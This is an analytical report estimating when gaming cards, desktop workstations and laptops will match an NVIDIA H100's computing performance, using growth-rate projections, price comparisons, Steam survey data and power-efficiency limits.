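The RTX 5090 went on sale on January 30, 2025. The H100's TPP is 2.36 times as high (15,824 ÷ 6,704), so gaming cards need 1.24 doublings to match it. At the middle rate of one doubling every 2.3 years, they would match it 2.85 years after the RTX 5090's launch, in December 2027.

| Rate | Doubling time, years | Calculated crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.43 | November 2026 |
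| Middle | 2.3 | December 2027 |
| Slow, since the RTX 3090 | 2.8 | July 2028 |
| Slow, since the RTX 2080 Ti | 3.4 | April 2029 |
| Slow, last generation only | 6.7 | May 2033 |

The first of these dates has already passed. In November 2026 the best gaming card on sale was the RTX 5090, with 42% of an H100's TPP, so gaming cards have not kept up with the fast rate. NVIDIA has not launched a new generation yet, and the fast-rate curve keeps rising in the meantime. A flagship launched in January 2028 would need about 4.1 times the RTX 5090's TPP to be back on the curve, and no GeForce generation has gained nearly that much.

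Older cards allow a further test. Someone who had known the H100's score and applied the same two rates to each earlier flagship would have calculated these dates:

| Starting card | Crossing date at the fast rate | Crossing date at the middle rate |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | March 2023 | November 2025 |
| RTX 3090 | September 2024 | March 2027 |
| RTX 4090 | January 2025 | June 2026 |
| RTX 5090 | November 2026 | December 2027 |

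Every date in the fast column was too early. The date calculated from the RTX 4090 was January 2025, the month the RTX 5090 came out with less than half of the required performance.

The middle rate does better, but its projections from the RTX 2080 Ti and the RTX 4090 both gave dates that have passed without a gaming card matching the H100. The two misses aren't independent, because the weak RTX 5090 generation contributes to both. Still, they are a reason to treat December 2027 as optimistic for gaming cards and to give more weight to the 2028 and 2029 dates, which are based on gaming cards' own record.

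### What the next flagship would need

A successor to the RTX 5090 would need 989 dense TFLOP/s in FP16 with 16-bit accumulation to match the H100. If NVIDIA keeps advertising FP4 speed with sparsity, its product page would list about 7,900 "AI TOPS", up from 3,352 for the RTX 5090.

That is a gain of 136% in one generation, slightly more than the record gain of the RTX 4090. The table below shows the result if the next two flagships each improved by the same percentage. The 54% is the average gain over the three generations since the RTX 2080 Ti.

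| Gain per generation | First successor, share of an H100 | Second successor, share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 27%, as from the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 54%, the average | 0.65 | 1.01 |
| 132%, as from the RTX 3090 to the RTX 4090 | 0.98 | 2.28 |

With average gains, the second successor would be the first gaming card to match the H100. Even if the first successor equaled the record gain, it would fall just short, although a slightly higher clock speed would make up the difference.

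NVIDIA could release a faster gaming card in the current generation, but it would still fall short of the H100. The RTX 5090 uses 170 of the 192 SMs on its chip. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* notes that the RTX PRO 6000, a more expensive workstation card, uses 188 SMs of the same chip. A gaming card with all 192 would reach 0.48 of an H100's performance at the RTX 5090's clock speed.

With the present Tensor Cores, a card running at 3 GHz would need about 322 SMs to match the H100, nearly twice as many as the RTX 5090 has. But NVIDIA could also make the Tensor Cores larger. The H100 has only 132 SMs and is faster because its Tensor Cores do far more work per clock cycle. If NVIDIA doubled the work per SM in its gaming cards, a further 18% gain from more SMs or a faster clock would close the gap. The crossing date therefore depends partly on a product decision, which growth rates can't predict.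 So far NVIDIA has kept such Tensor Cores out of its gaming cards, and protecting data-center sales is a reason to continue.

### Announcements and rumors

NVIDIA has not announced a launch date, price or specifications for the next GeForce generation. The press calls it the RTX 60 series and expects it to use Rubin, the architecture that follows Blackwell. On December 1, 2026, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* still relied on leaks.

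Rumors conflict on when the RTX 60 series will launch. In mid-September 2026, *New rumor suggests GeForce RTX 60 Series and RTX Rubin release date* (Andreadis, 2026) relayed a claim that the series was on track for the first half of 2027. A week later, *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a prominent leaker's claim of a later launch, with gaming given lower priority than data-center products. *RTX 60 GPUs reportedly slip to 2028* (TweakTown, 2026) cited several leakers who expected a 2028 launch and noted that such a delay would break GeForce's decade-long pattern of launches every two years.

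More recent reports broadly agree. Niederste-Berg, in *NVIDIA priorisiert KI-Rechenzentren*, cited an insider who expected no Rubin gaming cards before 2028 and a cheaper model, the RTX 6060, only in 2029. TechPowerUp also mentioned recent industry talk of a 2028 release. However, these reports may be repeating the same rumor rather than drawing on independent sources, and leaked launch dates can be wrong or go out of date when a company changes its plans.

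One rumor puts the next flagship in the first half of 2027. If NVIDIA then returns to its usual release schedule, the one after that would arrive around 2029, close to the April 2029 match date projected from the record since the RTX 2080 Ti. If the next flagship instead arrives in 2028, the other rumored date, its successor would probably not come out before 2030. The RTX 5090 would then still be the best card on sale in December 2027, the match date projected from the middle rate, and a match in 2028 would require another jump at least as large as the RTX 4090's.

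### AMD's best card

AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor in gaming cards, is further from matching the H100 than NVIDIA is. Its best current card is the Radeon RX 9070 XT, the flagship of its RDNA 4 generation according to Tom's Hardware's *Radeon RX 9070 XT finally appears in Steam Hardware Survey*. AMD rates the card at about 195 dense TFLOP/s in FP16, which gives it a TPP of about 3,120. That is 0.20 of the H100's TPP and a little less than half of the RTX 5090's.

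Much of this difference comes from chip size. The RTX 5090's chip covers 750 square millimeters, and Chips and Cheese describes it as part of NVIDIA's long tradition of building giant GPUs. The chip in AMD's card is less than half as large. AMD would need 2.3 doublings to match the H100. Counting from the card's launch in March 2025, that would take until mid-2028 at the fast rate and mid-2030 at the middle rate. The date when gaming cards match the H100 therefore depends on NVIDIA, unless AMD builds a much larger chip.

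A slower card can be the cheaper way to pass the 16-H100 line. It takes 82 RX 9070 XTs, which cost about $49,000 at the launch price of $599 each, compared with $76,000 for 38 RTX 5090s. But the buyer would have to house and connect more than twice as many cards, and the extra computers could easily use up the savings.

### The typical gaming PC

When the best gaming card matches the H100, very few gaming PCs will contain that card. Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, surveys its users' hardware every month. In an early-2026 survey, the RTX 5090, currently the best gaming card, was in 0.37% of PCs, or about one in 270.

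The RTX 5070 was the most common card in November 2026, found in 3.68% of the PCs surveyed, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026). The RTX 3060, a five-year-old model (Schroth, *November Steam Survey*, 2026), followed at 3.57%. The RTX 5070 has a TPP of 1,976, or 0.12 of an H100. The RTX 3060 has 28 SMs running at 1.78 GHz, each performing 1,024 operations per tick, which gives 51 TFLOP/s and a TPP of about 816, or 0.05 of an H100. It would take 129 RTX 5070s or 311 RTX 3060s to pass the 16-H100 line.

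Valve publishes the share of each model but no median. The median PC is almost certainly slower than one with an RTX 5070. In spring 2026, TweakTown's *Latest Steam data shows GeForce RTX 50 Series growth* put all RTX 50 cards at just over 10% of Steam gamers, and older cards of similar speed are also a minority. The RTX 3060 is probably close to the median, since many PCs have somewhat faster cards, such as the RTX 4060 at around 4%, and many others have slower cards, such as the RTX 3050 and the GTX 1650, or slower laptop chips and processors with built-in graphics.

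One way to measure how far the median trails is to ask when NVIDIA's flagship first passed the same level:

- If the median PC has an RTX 3060, the flagship passed it in September 2018 with the RTX 2080 Ti. The median is then about eight years behind.
- If the median PC has an RTX 5070, which is generous, the flagship passed it in September 2020 with the RTX 3090. The median is then about six years behind.

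Eight years seems the better estimate. It can be checked against the longer GeForce records, which give doubling times of 2.8 to 3.4 years. The RTX 5090 has 8.2 times the TPP of an RTX 3060, or about three doublings, which would take about eight to ten years at those rates.

The survey is too noisy for anything more exact. It covers only Steam users who agree to take part, and its mix of countries can change abruptly. In another edition, the RTX 5070 gained 2.3 percentage points in one month, which purchases alone can hardly explain. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's RTX 5070 leaps to top of the Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) suggested that a change in the number of Chinese participants was behind a similar leap in February. Published reports also differ. Schroth reported the RTX 5070 and the RTX 3060 tied at 3.78% in October, while TechPowerUp's figures imply 3.56% for the RTX 5070 that month. A shift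 of a few points could move the median from one mid-range card to another, but not close to the flagship.

The median PC needs its own crossing date, calculated from the survey date rather than a card's launch, because the survey shows what people own at that time. Starting from an RTX 3060 in November 2026, the gap to the H100 is a factor of 19, or 4.3 doublings. The middle rate gives 2036, and the longer GeForce records give 2038 to 2041. These dates assume that the typical PC improves as quickly as the best one, which is doubtful while people keep their cards for longer. In spring 2026, TweakTown expected the RTX 3060 to return to shops because data centers were using up the supply of newer chips and memory. It thought the card's return could keep it dominant for a while.

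## Desktop workstations

A workstation is a desktop computer for professional work such as engineering, film effects or software development. The smallest ones used for AI do about a sixteenth as much arithmetic per second as an H100, while the largest contain a newer data-center chip and do several times as much. A single date for when workstations match the H100 would therefore mean little, so it makes more sense to treat small unified-memory computers, professional graphics cards and deskside machines with data-center chips separately.

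### Small computers with unified memory

A unified-memory computer has a single pool of memory shared by the processor and the graphics processor, whereas in an ordinary gaming PC the processor and the graphics card each have their own. The shared pool is usually much larger than a gaming card's memory, which is why people buy these machines to run large models at home, but their computing speed is modest.

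NVIDIA's DGX Spark went on sale on October 15, 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's DGX Spark AI mini-PC goes up for sale October 15*, and originally cost $3,999. NVIDIA advertises one petaFLOP, or 1,000 TFLOP/s, which its *DGX Spark datasheet* describes in a footnote as a theoretical FP4 figure with sparsity. Halving it to remove the effect of sparsity gives 500 dense TFLOP/s, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 2,000, or 0.13 of an H100. That is about the same as an RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card.

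Passing the 16-H100 line would take 127 DGX Sparks. At the original price they would cost about $508,000, roughly as much as 16 H100s and nearly seven times as much as the 38 RTX 5090s that would also pass it. There is little reason to choose the DGX Spark for a cluster's arithmetic, although its large memory would bring a cluster to the draft's separate memory limit much sooner. NVIDIA has since raised the price to $4,699, citing a memory shortage (*2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). By October, Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, reported a starting price of $4,999 for a version with half the memory.

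The H100's TPP is 7.9 times the DGX Spark's, which is just under three doublings. At the middle rate:

October 2025 + 2.3 × 2.98 years = August 2032

The fast rate gives January 2030.

Apple's competing desktop is the Mac Studio. The version with Apple's best chip, the M5 Ultra, reached customers on September 22, 2026. RedShark News (2026) lists a starting price of $5,499, and T3's *New Apple Mac Studio goes straight to M5 Max and M5 Ultra* (2026) lists the most expensive configuration at $18,299. Apple compares the M5 Ultra's AI performance with that of its older chips but gives no figure in FLOP/s, so its score has to come from measurements.

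The M5 Ultra consists of two M5 Max chips joined together. *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026) timed matrix multiplication on a single M5 Max and reached up to 65.6 TFLOP/s in FP16. Doubling that gives 131 TFLOP/s and a TPP of about 2,100, which is also about 0.13 of the H100's. The 8-bit measurements give nearly the same TPP. This estimate is probably a little low, because it compares a measured speed with the H100's theoretical peak. The test machine could also run on battery, so it was a laptop, and a desktop may cool the chip better. But doubling assumes that joining two chips loses no speed.

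AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips combine a processor and a fairly large graphics unit in one package. AMD rates the Ryzen AI Max+ 395 at 60 TFLOP/s in FP16 and its 2026 successor, the Max+ PRO 495, at 61. The newer chip's TPP is 976, or 0.06 of an H100. According to StorageReview's *AMD Expands Local AI PC Portfolio with Ryzen AI Halo Developer Platform*, AMD planned to move its own small desktop, the Ryzen AI Halo, to the new series in the third quarter of 2026. The dates below assume September.

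| Machine | TPP | Share of an H100 | Needed to pass the line | Date at fast rate | Date at middle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | 0.13 | 127 | January 2030 | August 2032 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra (estimated) | 2,100 | 0.13 | 121 | November 2030 | June 2033 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495 | 976 | 0.06 | 260 | Mid-2032 | Late 2035 |

The Mac Studio's dates are later than the DGX Spark's even though its score is slightly higher, because it came out 11 months later.

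Power limits make the fast rate hard to believe for these machines. AMD's chip has a default limit of 120 watts, which covers the processor as well as the graphics unit. To match an H100 within that limit, a chip would need a TPP of 132 per watt. The H100 has 23 per watt and the RTX 5090 about 12. NVIDIA could let the RTX 5090 draw more power than its predecessor, but a small, quiet computer would not stay small and quiet if its manufacturer did this repeatedly.

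### Why their growth rate is hard to fit

The slow rate is supposed to come from a class's own growth record, but desktop workstations barely have one. NVIDIA's line has offered the same level of performance since it began, so there is no growth to measure. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced a Windows relative of the DGX Spark in November 2026, 13 months after the original, still with up to one petaFLOP and 128 GB of memory. Starting the middle rate from the newer machine would delay the crossing date by the same 13 months, from August 2032 to September 2033.

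AMD's two generations are nearly the same. HotHardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Max 400* found almost no changes in the specifications apart from slightly higher clock speeds. The main difference is the maximum memory, which rose from 128 GB to 192 GB according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Ryzen AI Max 400 Gorgon Halo*. Going from 60 to 61 TFLOP/s in about a year and a half implies a doubling time of 63 years. At that rate, the formula has AMD's small desktops matching the H100 around 2280, which is not a credible forecast.

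Apple has the longest record, but most of the improvement came with the M5 Ultra. It is the first Ultra chip with Neural Accelerators, Apple's name for matrix multiplication units that do much the same job as NVIDIA's Tensor Cores. Apple (2026) puts the chip's peak AI performance at up to 4.5 times that of the M3 Ultra and more than 6 times that of the M1 Ultra. These ratios imply that the M3 Ultra's peak was only about a third higher than the M1 Ultra's.

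| Period | Gain | Doubling time, years | Crossing date from the M5 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Ultra (March 2022) to M3 Ultra (March 2025) | 1.3 times | 7.2 | 2047 |
| M3 Ultra to M5 Ultra (September 2026) | 4.5 times | 0.7 | 2028 |
| M1 Ultra to M5 Ultra | 6 times | 1.7 | 2031 |

The 2028 date assumes that Apple can add something as valuable as the Neural Accelerators every year and a half, while the 2047 date assumes that it never does so again. The full record gives a date between the two, but it contains only one jump in four and a half years, so its doubling time would be very different if measured a year earlier.

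Even the size of the gain is uncertain. Apple (2026) gave slightly different ratios when it announced the Mac Studio, 4.3 times the M3 Ultra and 9.8 times the M1 Ultra. Apple also uses 9.8 as the speedup for prompt processing in one program, so that ratio may not describe peak arithmetic.

That leaves the middle rate, which Epoch AI derived from other products. Small desktops face tighter limits on heat and price than most of the chips in its data. The middle-rate dates of 2032 and 2033 are reasonable placeholders, but the flat updates from NVIDIA and AMD are a reason to expect later ones. Each company could change that with one new chip, since neither has yet replaced the graphics design its line started with.

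### Professional graphics cards

NVIDIA's best professional card for an ordinary workstation tower is the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition, which went on sale in spring 2025. Later that year, Tom's Hardware put its price at more than $8,000, not including the computer. The card has 96 GB of memory, three times as much as the RTX 5090.

NVIDIA advertises the card at 4,000 AI TOPS, which its datasheet notes is FP4 with sparsity. NVIDIA's more detailed table lists 2,015 dense TFLOP/s in FP4 and 503.8 in FP16. Both dense figures give a TPP of about 8,060, or 0.51 of an H100. Passing the 16-H100 line takes 32 cards, which cost at least $256,000.

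The professional card uses the same chip as the RTX 5090, with more of it active and a higher clock speed, but it is only 20% faster when totals are kept in 16 bits. With 32-bit totals, the RTX 5090 drops to half speed while the professional card keeps its full speed, making the professional card 2.4 times as fast. Since the chip is the same, NVIDIA evidently chose to slow down its gaming cards. The professional card costs about four times as much, partly because of its full speed with 32-bit totals and partly because of its memory.

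NVIDIA's table covers three generations, enough to estimate a rough growth rate. The latest generation comes in two versions, and one, the Max-Q, has the same power limit as the older cards.

| Card | On sale | Dense FP16, TFLOP/s | TPP | Share of an H100 | Power, watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | December 2020 | 154.8 | 2,477 | 0.16 | 300 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | December 2022 | 364 | 5,824 | 0.37 | 300 |
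| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q | Spring 2025 | 438.9 | 7,022 | 0.44 | 300 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation | Spring 2025 | 503.8 | 8,061 | 0.51 | 600 |

From the RTX A6000 to the 600-watt card, performance doubled every 2.5 years. In the last generation alone, the doubling time was 5 years. The H100's TPP is 1.96 times that of the best card, so a little less than one doubling remains. Counting from April 2025:

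| Rate | Doubling time, years | Calculated crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.43 | September 2026 |
| Middle | 2.3 | July 2027 |
| Slow, since the RTX A6000 | 2.5 | October 2027 |
| Slow, last generation only | 5.0 | February 2030 |

The fast-rate date has already passed without a card that matches the H100. The two 2027 dates also look early, because they depend on when NVIDIA releases its next large graphics chip. Each of the three professional generations used the same chip as the contemporary gaming flagship and came out about two or three months after it. If the next gaming flagship arrives in 2028, as most recent rumors suggest, a matching professional card in 2027 would break that pattern.

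The next card would also have to be 96% faster than the current one. The RTX 6000 Ada gained 135% over its predecessor and the RTX PRO 6000 gained 38%, an average of about 80% per generation. An average gain would bring the next card to 0.92 of an H100. Much of the latest gain came from doubling the power limit, which NVIDIA will find hard to repeat in a card for an ordinary tower. At a constant 300 watts, the gain was only 21%. Matching the H100 in 2028 therefore seems possible, but only with an above-average gain, and 2030 is about as likely.

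These dates are for a single card. A workstation can hold more than one, and two RTX PRO 6000s have a combined TPP of 16,122, just above that of an H100. By that measure, a desktop computer has been able to match the H100 since spring 2025. Together, the two cards draw 1,200 watts and cost more than $16,000.

### Deskside machines with a data-center chip

NVIDIA's DGX Station does not need a projection. It is a tower that contains a B300, a data-center GPU two generations of product names later than the H100, together with a 72-core processor. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* (2026) reported that computer makers began taking orders in March 2026, a year after NVIDIA first announced the machine. The datasheet that NVIDIA issued in August 2026 gives these speeds:

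| Format | Advertised, TFLOP/s | Dense, TFLOP/s | TPP | Share of an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 20,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| FP8 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| FP16 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit integers | 330 | 165 | 1,320 | 0.08 |

Halving the advertised speed usually gives the dense speed, but for FP4 the dense speed is three quarters of the sparse one. NVIDIA cut the B300's speed on 8-bit integers (last row) so far that ranking by that format alone would put the DGX Station below a DGX Spark. The DGX Station clearly exceeds one H100 on all of the floating-point formats. Five DGX Stations would pass the 16-H100 line if the FP4 score counts, or seven on the FP8 and FP16 scores.

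Whether this machine counts as consumer hardware depends mostly on its price. ServeTheHome heard prices of about $100,000 to $125,000 and thought it highly unlikely that any would sell for less than $80,000. At $100,000, the machine costs $26,000 to $40,000 per H100-equivalent, which is about the price of an H100, so it gives private buyers no cheaper way to get this much computing power.

The DGX Station's design also suggests that it is mainly for organizations. Its main board has no display outputs by default. NVIDIA advertises it as a server that up to seven team members can share, and ServeTheHome describes it as closer to a workgroup server. NVIDIA aims the Windows version at enterprises. An individual with enough money could buy a DGX Station, but it seems right to exclude it from a consumer crossing date.

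The complete machine draws up to 1,600 watts, which ServeTheHome gives as the limit for an ordinary North American outlet. Electricity therefore does not keep home computers below the H100. One outlet can power at least two and a half H100-equivalents if someone is willing to pay for the chip.

### Measured speeds

All of these scores except Apple's use theoretical peaks. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) tested larger chips (the B200, B300 and RTX PRO 6000) on large matrix multiplications, and nearly all the results reached at least half of the advertised peak for their format. The exception was FP4 on the B300, which stayed below a third of its peak with one of NVIDIA's software libraries and reached about half with another. The DGX Station's score of 3.8 depends on FP4, so it is less reliable than its score of 2.5. Memory bandwidth also falls short of its rating. *DGEMM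 with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) measured 1,490 GB per second on an RTX PRO 6000, which is rated at 1,792.

More performance is lost when several machines are connected. Apple says a cluster of four Mac Studios runs AI models up to three times as fast as one, so at least a quarter of their combined performance is lost. Estimates such as 121 Mac Studios for 16 H100s assume no loss.

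Tests on real models can rank machines very differently than TPP does. In *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared a DGX Spark, on loan from NVIDIA, with an M4 Pro Mac Mini and rented data-center GPUs. In his first test, which used a ready-made model with 20 billion parameters, the DGX Spark and the Mac Mini both produced about 45 tokens (word fragments) per second.

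Raschka then wrote a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters and had it answer simple prompts. The DGX Spark ran it much faster than the Mac Mini and roughly as fast as an H100 that cost six times as much. The H100 is rated at about eight times the DGX Spark's TPP and 12 times its memory bandwidth. The similar speeds suggest that neither TPP nor bandwidth was the limit, and that both machines spent much of their time on overhead such as starting many small operations.

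A longer test used 500 mathematics problems. A basic version of the model wrote an average of 97 tokens per answer, while a version trained to reason step by step wrote 1,361. The DGX Spark was faster than the H100 when the machines worked on one problem at a time, but the H100 was clearly faster when they worked on 128 at once. Raschka attributes this to the H100's memory bandwidth, though larger batches also make more use of its arithmetic units. A single user chatting with a small model may therefore notice no difference between the two machines, but training is much more like the batched case.

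Raschka had no H100 available for the training tests and used an A100, NVIDIA's previous data-center chip. The tests were short runs of initial training, fine-tuning on example answers, and tuning on preferences between answers, all on a model with 355 million parameters. The DGX Spark and the A100 were much faster than the Mac Mini in all three. Raschka concluded that the DGX Spark suits small training jobs and prototypes, but cannot replace an A100 or H100 for large-scale training.

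## Laptops

A laptop has to cool its chips in a thin case and sometimes run on a battery, so it is slower at arithmetic than a desktop of the same age. Gaming laptops have a separate graphics chip, and the fastest reach about a fifth to a quarter of an H100's speed. High-end laptops with unified memory reach between a fifteenth and an eighth. The newest ordinary laptops, whose processors include a small AI unit, reach between about a fiftieth and a thirtieth.

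### Gaming laptops

NVIDIA's fastest laptop chip, the RTX 5090 Laptop GPU, shares a name with the desktop RTX 5090 but has fewer than half as many general-purpose cores (10,496 compared with 21,760). It draws 95 to 150 watts, depending on the laptop, while the desktop card draws 575.

NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5090 laptop chip at 1,824 AI TOPS without naming a number format. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Laptop 150W Full Specs*, a hardware database page from hmc-tech, lists the figure as FP4 with sparsity. Halving it gives 912 dense TFLOP/s, and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 3,648, or 0.23 of an H100. Seventy of these laptops would exceed the 16-H100 threshold.

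That score is probably too high, because the laptop chip's advertised speed, unlike the desktop card's, doesn't match its listed clock speed. It has 82 SMs, and if each does 1,024 operations per tick, as in the desktop cards, the clock would have to run at 2.72 GHz to deliver 1,824 TOPS. NVIDIA lists a top boost clock of 2.16 GHz. At that speed the TPP is about 2,900, or 0.18 of H100. LaptopMedia's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 (Laptop)* lists 363 TOPS for 8-bit integers, which gives the same result. The chip may exceed its listed clock in short bursts, but a training run lasts for days.

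Two laptops with the same chip can differ in speed by about a third, depending on their design. NVIDIA lists boost clocks as low as 1.6 GHz, presumably for thin laptops that limit the chip to 95 watts. Such a laptop would score 0.14.

The dates below count from March 2025, since LaptopMedia gives the first quarter of 2025 as the release date.

| Rate | Doubling time, years | Date from the advertised score | Date from the listed clock |
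|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.43 | March 2028 | September 2028 |
| Middle | 2.3 | January 2030 | October 2030 |
| Desktop gaming cards since the RTX 2080 Ti | 3.4 | 2032 | 2033 |
| Slow, last laptop generation only | about 5 or 11 | 2036 | 2052 |

The last row compares the chip with the RTX 4090 Laptop GPU of early 2023. NVIDIA advertises the 4090 at 686 AI TOPS, which must be an 8-bit figure because its generation does not support FP4. Its TPP is therefore 2,744, which makes the newer chip 33% faster. If TPP is calculated from the listed clocks instead, the gain is only 14%. One generation is too little evidence to support a date as late as 2052, but even the larger gain is much smaller than the middle rate implies.

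Applying the fast rate to the RTX 4090 Laptop GPU gives a match in September 2026, but the best gaming laptop at that time had less than a quarter of an H100's performance. The middle-rate date of January 2030 also looks too early. If the next two generations arrive in 2028 and 2030, as the desktop rumors and NVIDIA's usual gap between releases suggest, each would have to be more than twice as fast as the one before for the second to match the H100. Desktop cards have improved that much in one generation once since 2018. A match in the early 2030s seems more likely.

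### Laptops with unified memory

Apple publishes no FLOP/s figure for the M5 Max, the best chip in its MacBook Pro laptops. The timing test behind the Mac Studio estimate used a single M5 Max, which reached 65.6 TFLOP/s in FP16. That is a TPP of 1,050, or 0.07 of an H100. hmc-tech's *Apple 32-Core M5 Max* lists a smaller version of the chip at 53 TFLOP/s in BF16. Scaling this to the full 40 graphics cores gives 66 TFLOP/s, almost exactly the measured speed. hmc-tech lists FP16 at half the BF16 speed, but the measured FP16 speed contradicts that.

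Apple's previous laptop chip, the M4 Max, was far slower. *Rigel* (2026), a study of how it multiplies matrices, measured 14.8 TFLOP/s in FP16. *BaseRT* (2026), a paper on running language models on Apple hardware, attributes the difference to the dedicated matrix unit in each of the M5's graphics cores. Earlier Apple graphics chips multiplied matrices on their general-purpose units, where this work competed with every other instruction.

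Programs benefit from these units only if they are written to use them. On an M5 Pro, a smaller chip in the same family as the M5 Max, *BaseRT*'s software processed prompts up to 6.4 times as fast as llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models at home. The gain was smaller while the model wrote its answer, because memory bandwidth limited the speed.

Measured speed rose 4.4 times from the M4 Max to the M5 Max. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) dates the chips to October 2024 and March 2026, which implies a doubling time of about eight months. But *Rigel*'s test reached only about 46% of the theoretical limit of the M4 Max's general-purpose units. The M5 Max's measured speed is about twice that limit, which implies a doubling time of 1.4 years, close to the fast rate. Neither figure is a good guide to later generations, because both include the one-time gain from adding matrix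 units.

NVIDIA's competing product, RTX Spark, is the Windows counterpart of the DGX Spark and comes in laptops and small desktops. According to Timm's *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test*, its chip derives from the one in the DGX Spark. NVIDIA advertises the same one petaFLOP in FP4, so its TPP is also 2,000, or 0.13 of an H100's.

The clock speed confirms that the petaFLOP includes sparsity. Notebookinfo's *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X 6144-Core GPU Grafikkarte* lists 48 SMs and a boost clock of 2.35 GHz. At 1,024 operations per clock cycle per SM, that gives 115 dense TFLOP/s in FP16, or 923 TFLOP/s in FP4 with sparsity, slightly below the advertised figure. A laptop may not hold even that speed for long, because NVIDIA allows the chip only 45 to 80 watts in laptops, compared with 140 watts in desktops.

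RTX Spark laptops went on sale on October 16, 2026. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, gave a starting price of $2,599 and rated the chip's graphics and AI performance best in its class. Killian (2026), in *HP Omnibook Ultra 16 Review*, found excellent local AI performance but mediocre battery life in a $6,229 test configuration. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* also praised local AI performance, more than gaming performance. Endicott (2026), in *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers*, reported similar praise from other reviewers.

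These verdicts compare RTX Spark with other laptops, so they are little help in judging how close it comes to an H100. They also suggest who will buy it. In *ASUS ProArt P16 review*, Hardawar (2026) considered the ASUS model suitable only for AI enthusiasts.

| Laptop | On sale | TPP | Share of an H100 | Needed to pass the line | Date at fast rate | Date at middle rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
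| RTX Spark | October 2026 | 2,000 | 0.13 | 127 | January 2031 | August 2033 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max (measured) | March 2026 | 1,050 | 0.07 | 242 | October 2031 | March 2035 |

Even at the lowest price, 127 RTX Spark laptops would cost about $330,000, more than four times as much as the 38 desktop RTX 5090s that would also exceed the threshold.

### The power limit

The H100 draws up to 700 watts and has a TPP of about 23 per watt. The RTX 5090 Laptop GPU has 24 per watt based on its advertised performance, or 19 based on its listed clock speed. The laptop chip is already about as efficient as the H100, at least when it accumulates results in 16 bits. It is slower because it has about a fifth of the power. If an H100 could keep its efficiency at 150 watts, it would have 0.21 times its full TPP.

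The laptop chip is also much more efficient than the desktop RTX 5090, which has about 12 per watt. Raising a chip's clock speed usually requires a higher voltage, so power consumption rises faster than speed. Desktop cards use the extra power to run games faster, while laptop chips save much of it by running at lower clocks.

Laptop makers have little room to raise the graphics chip's power. Airlines generally limit carry-on laptop batteries to 100 watt-hours unless the passenger gets approval. A full battery of that size would run a 150-watt graphics chip for 40 minutes and a 700-watt one for less than nine minutes, even if nothing else in the laptop used any power. Plugging the laptop in removes the battery limit, but the fans still have to remove the heat.

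If the power stays fixed, all further progress has to come from more operations per watt. The efficiency a laptop needs is the H100's TPP divided by the watts available for graphics:

| Graphics power, watts | TPP per watt needed | Multiple of the H100's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 198 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 158 | 7.0 |
| 150 | 105 | 4.7 |
| 175 | 90 | 4.0 |

To match the H100 while drawing 150 watts, the RTX 5090 Laptop GPU would have to become 4.3 times as efficient based on its advertised score, or 5.5 times as efficient based on its listed clock speed.

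Epoch AI found in 2023 that performance per watt doubled every 3.0 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.7 years for GPUs in general, both slower than the 2.3 years for performance itself. Chips became faster partly by drawing more power, which a laptop cannot keep doing. Applying the two efficiency trends instead of the middle rate gives these dates:

| Laptop | Gain in efficiency needed | Date if efficiency doubles every 2.7 years | Date if it doubles every 3.0 years |
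|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 Laptop, advertised score | 4.3 times | Late 2030 | Mid-2031 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop, listed clock | 5.5 times | Late 2031 | Mid-2032 |
| RTX Spark | 7.9 times | Late 2034 | Late 2035 |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 15 times | Late 2036 | Late 2037 |

These dates seem more realistic than the middle-rate ones because they account for the power limit, but they could still be too late. Epoch AI's efficiency trends cover ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found much faster growth of 55.4% a year for data-center GPUs when they included Tensor Cores. At that pace, gaming laptops would match the H100 between mid-2028 and early 2029. But part of that growth came from the introduction of Tensor Cores, which gaming laptops already have.

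The latest laptop generation supports the slower trends. NVIDIA kept the maximum power at 150 watts, so the 14% to 33% performance gain came entirely from better efficiency. Even a 33% gain corresponds to a doubling time of about five years.

Apple's chips show how quickly adding specialized hardware can raise efficiency. The M4 Max drew about 42 watts in *Rigel*'s test, giving it a TPP of 5.6 per watt. Creative Strategies' *M5 Max* reports brief graphics peaks of around 80 watts on the newer chip. If the M5 Max draws that much during matrix work, it has a TPP of about 13 per watt, more than twice the M4 Max's. That is a little over half the H100's efficiency, so Apple may have easier improvements left than NVIDIA.

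### Ordinary laptops

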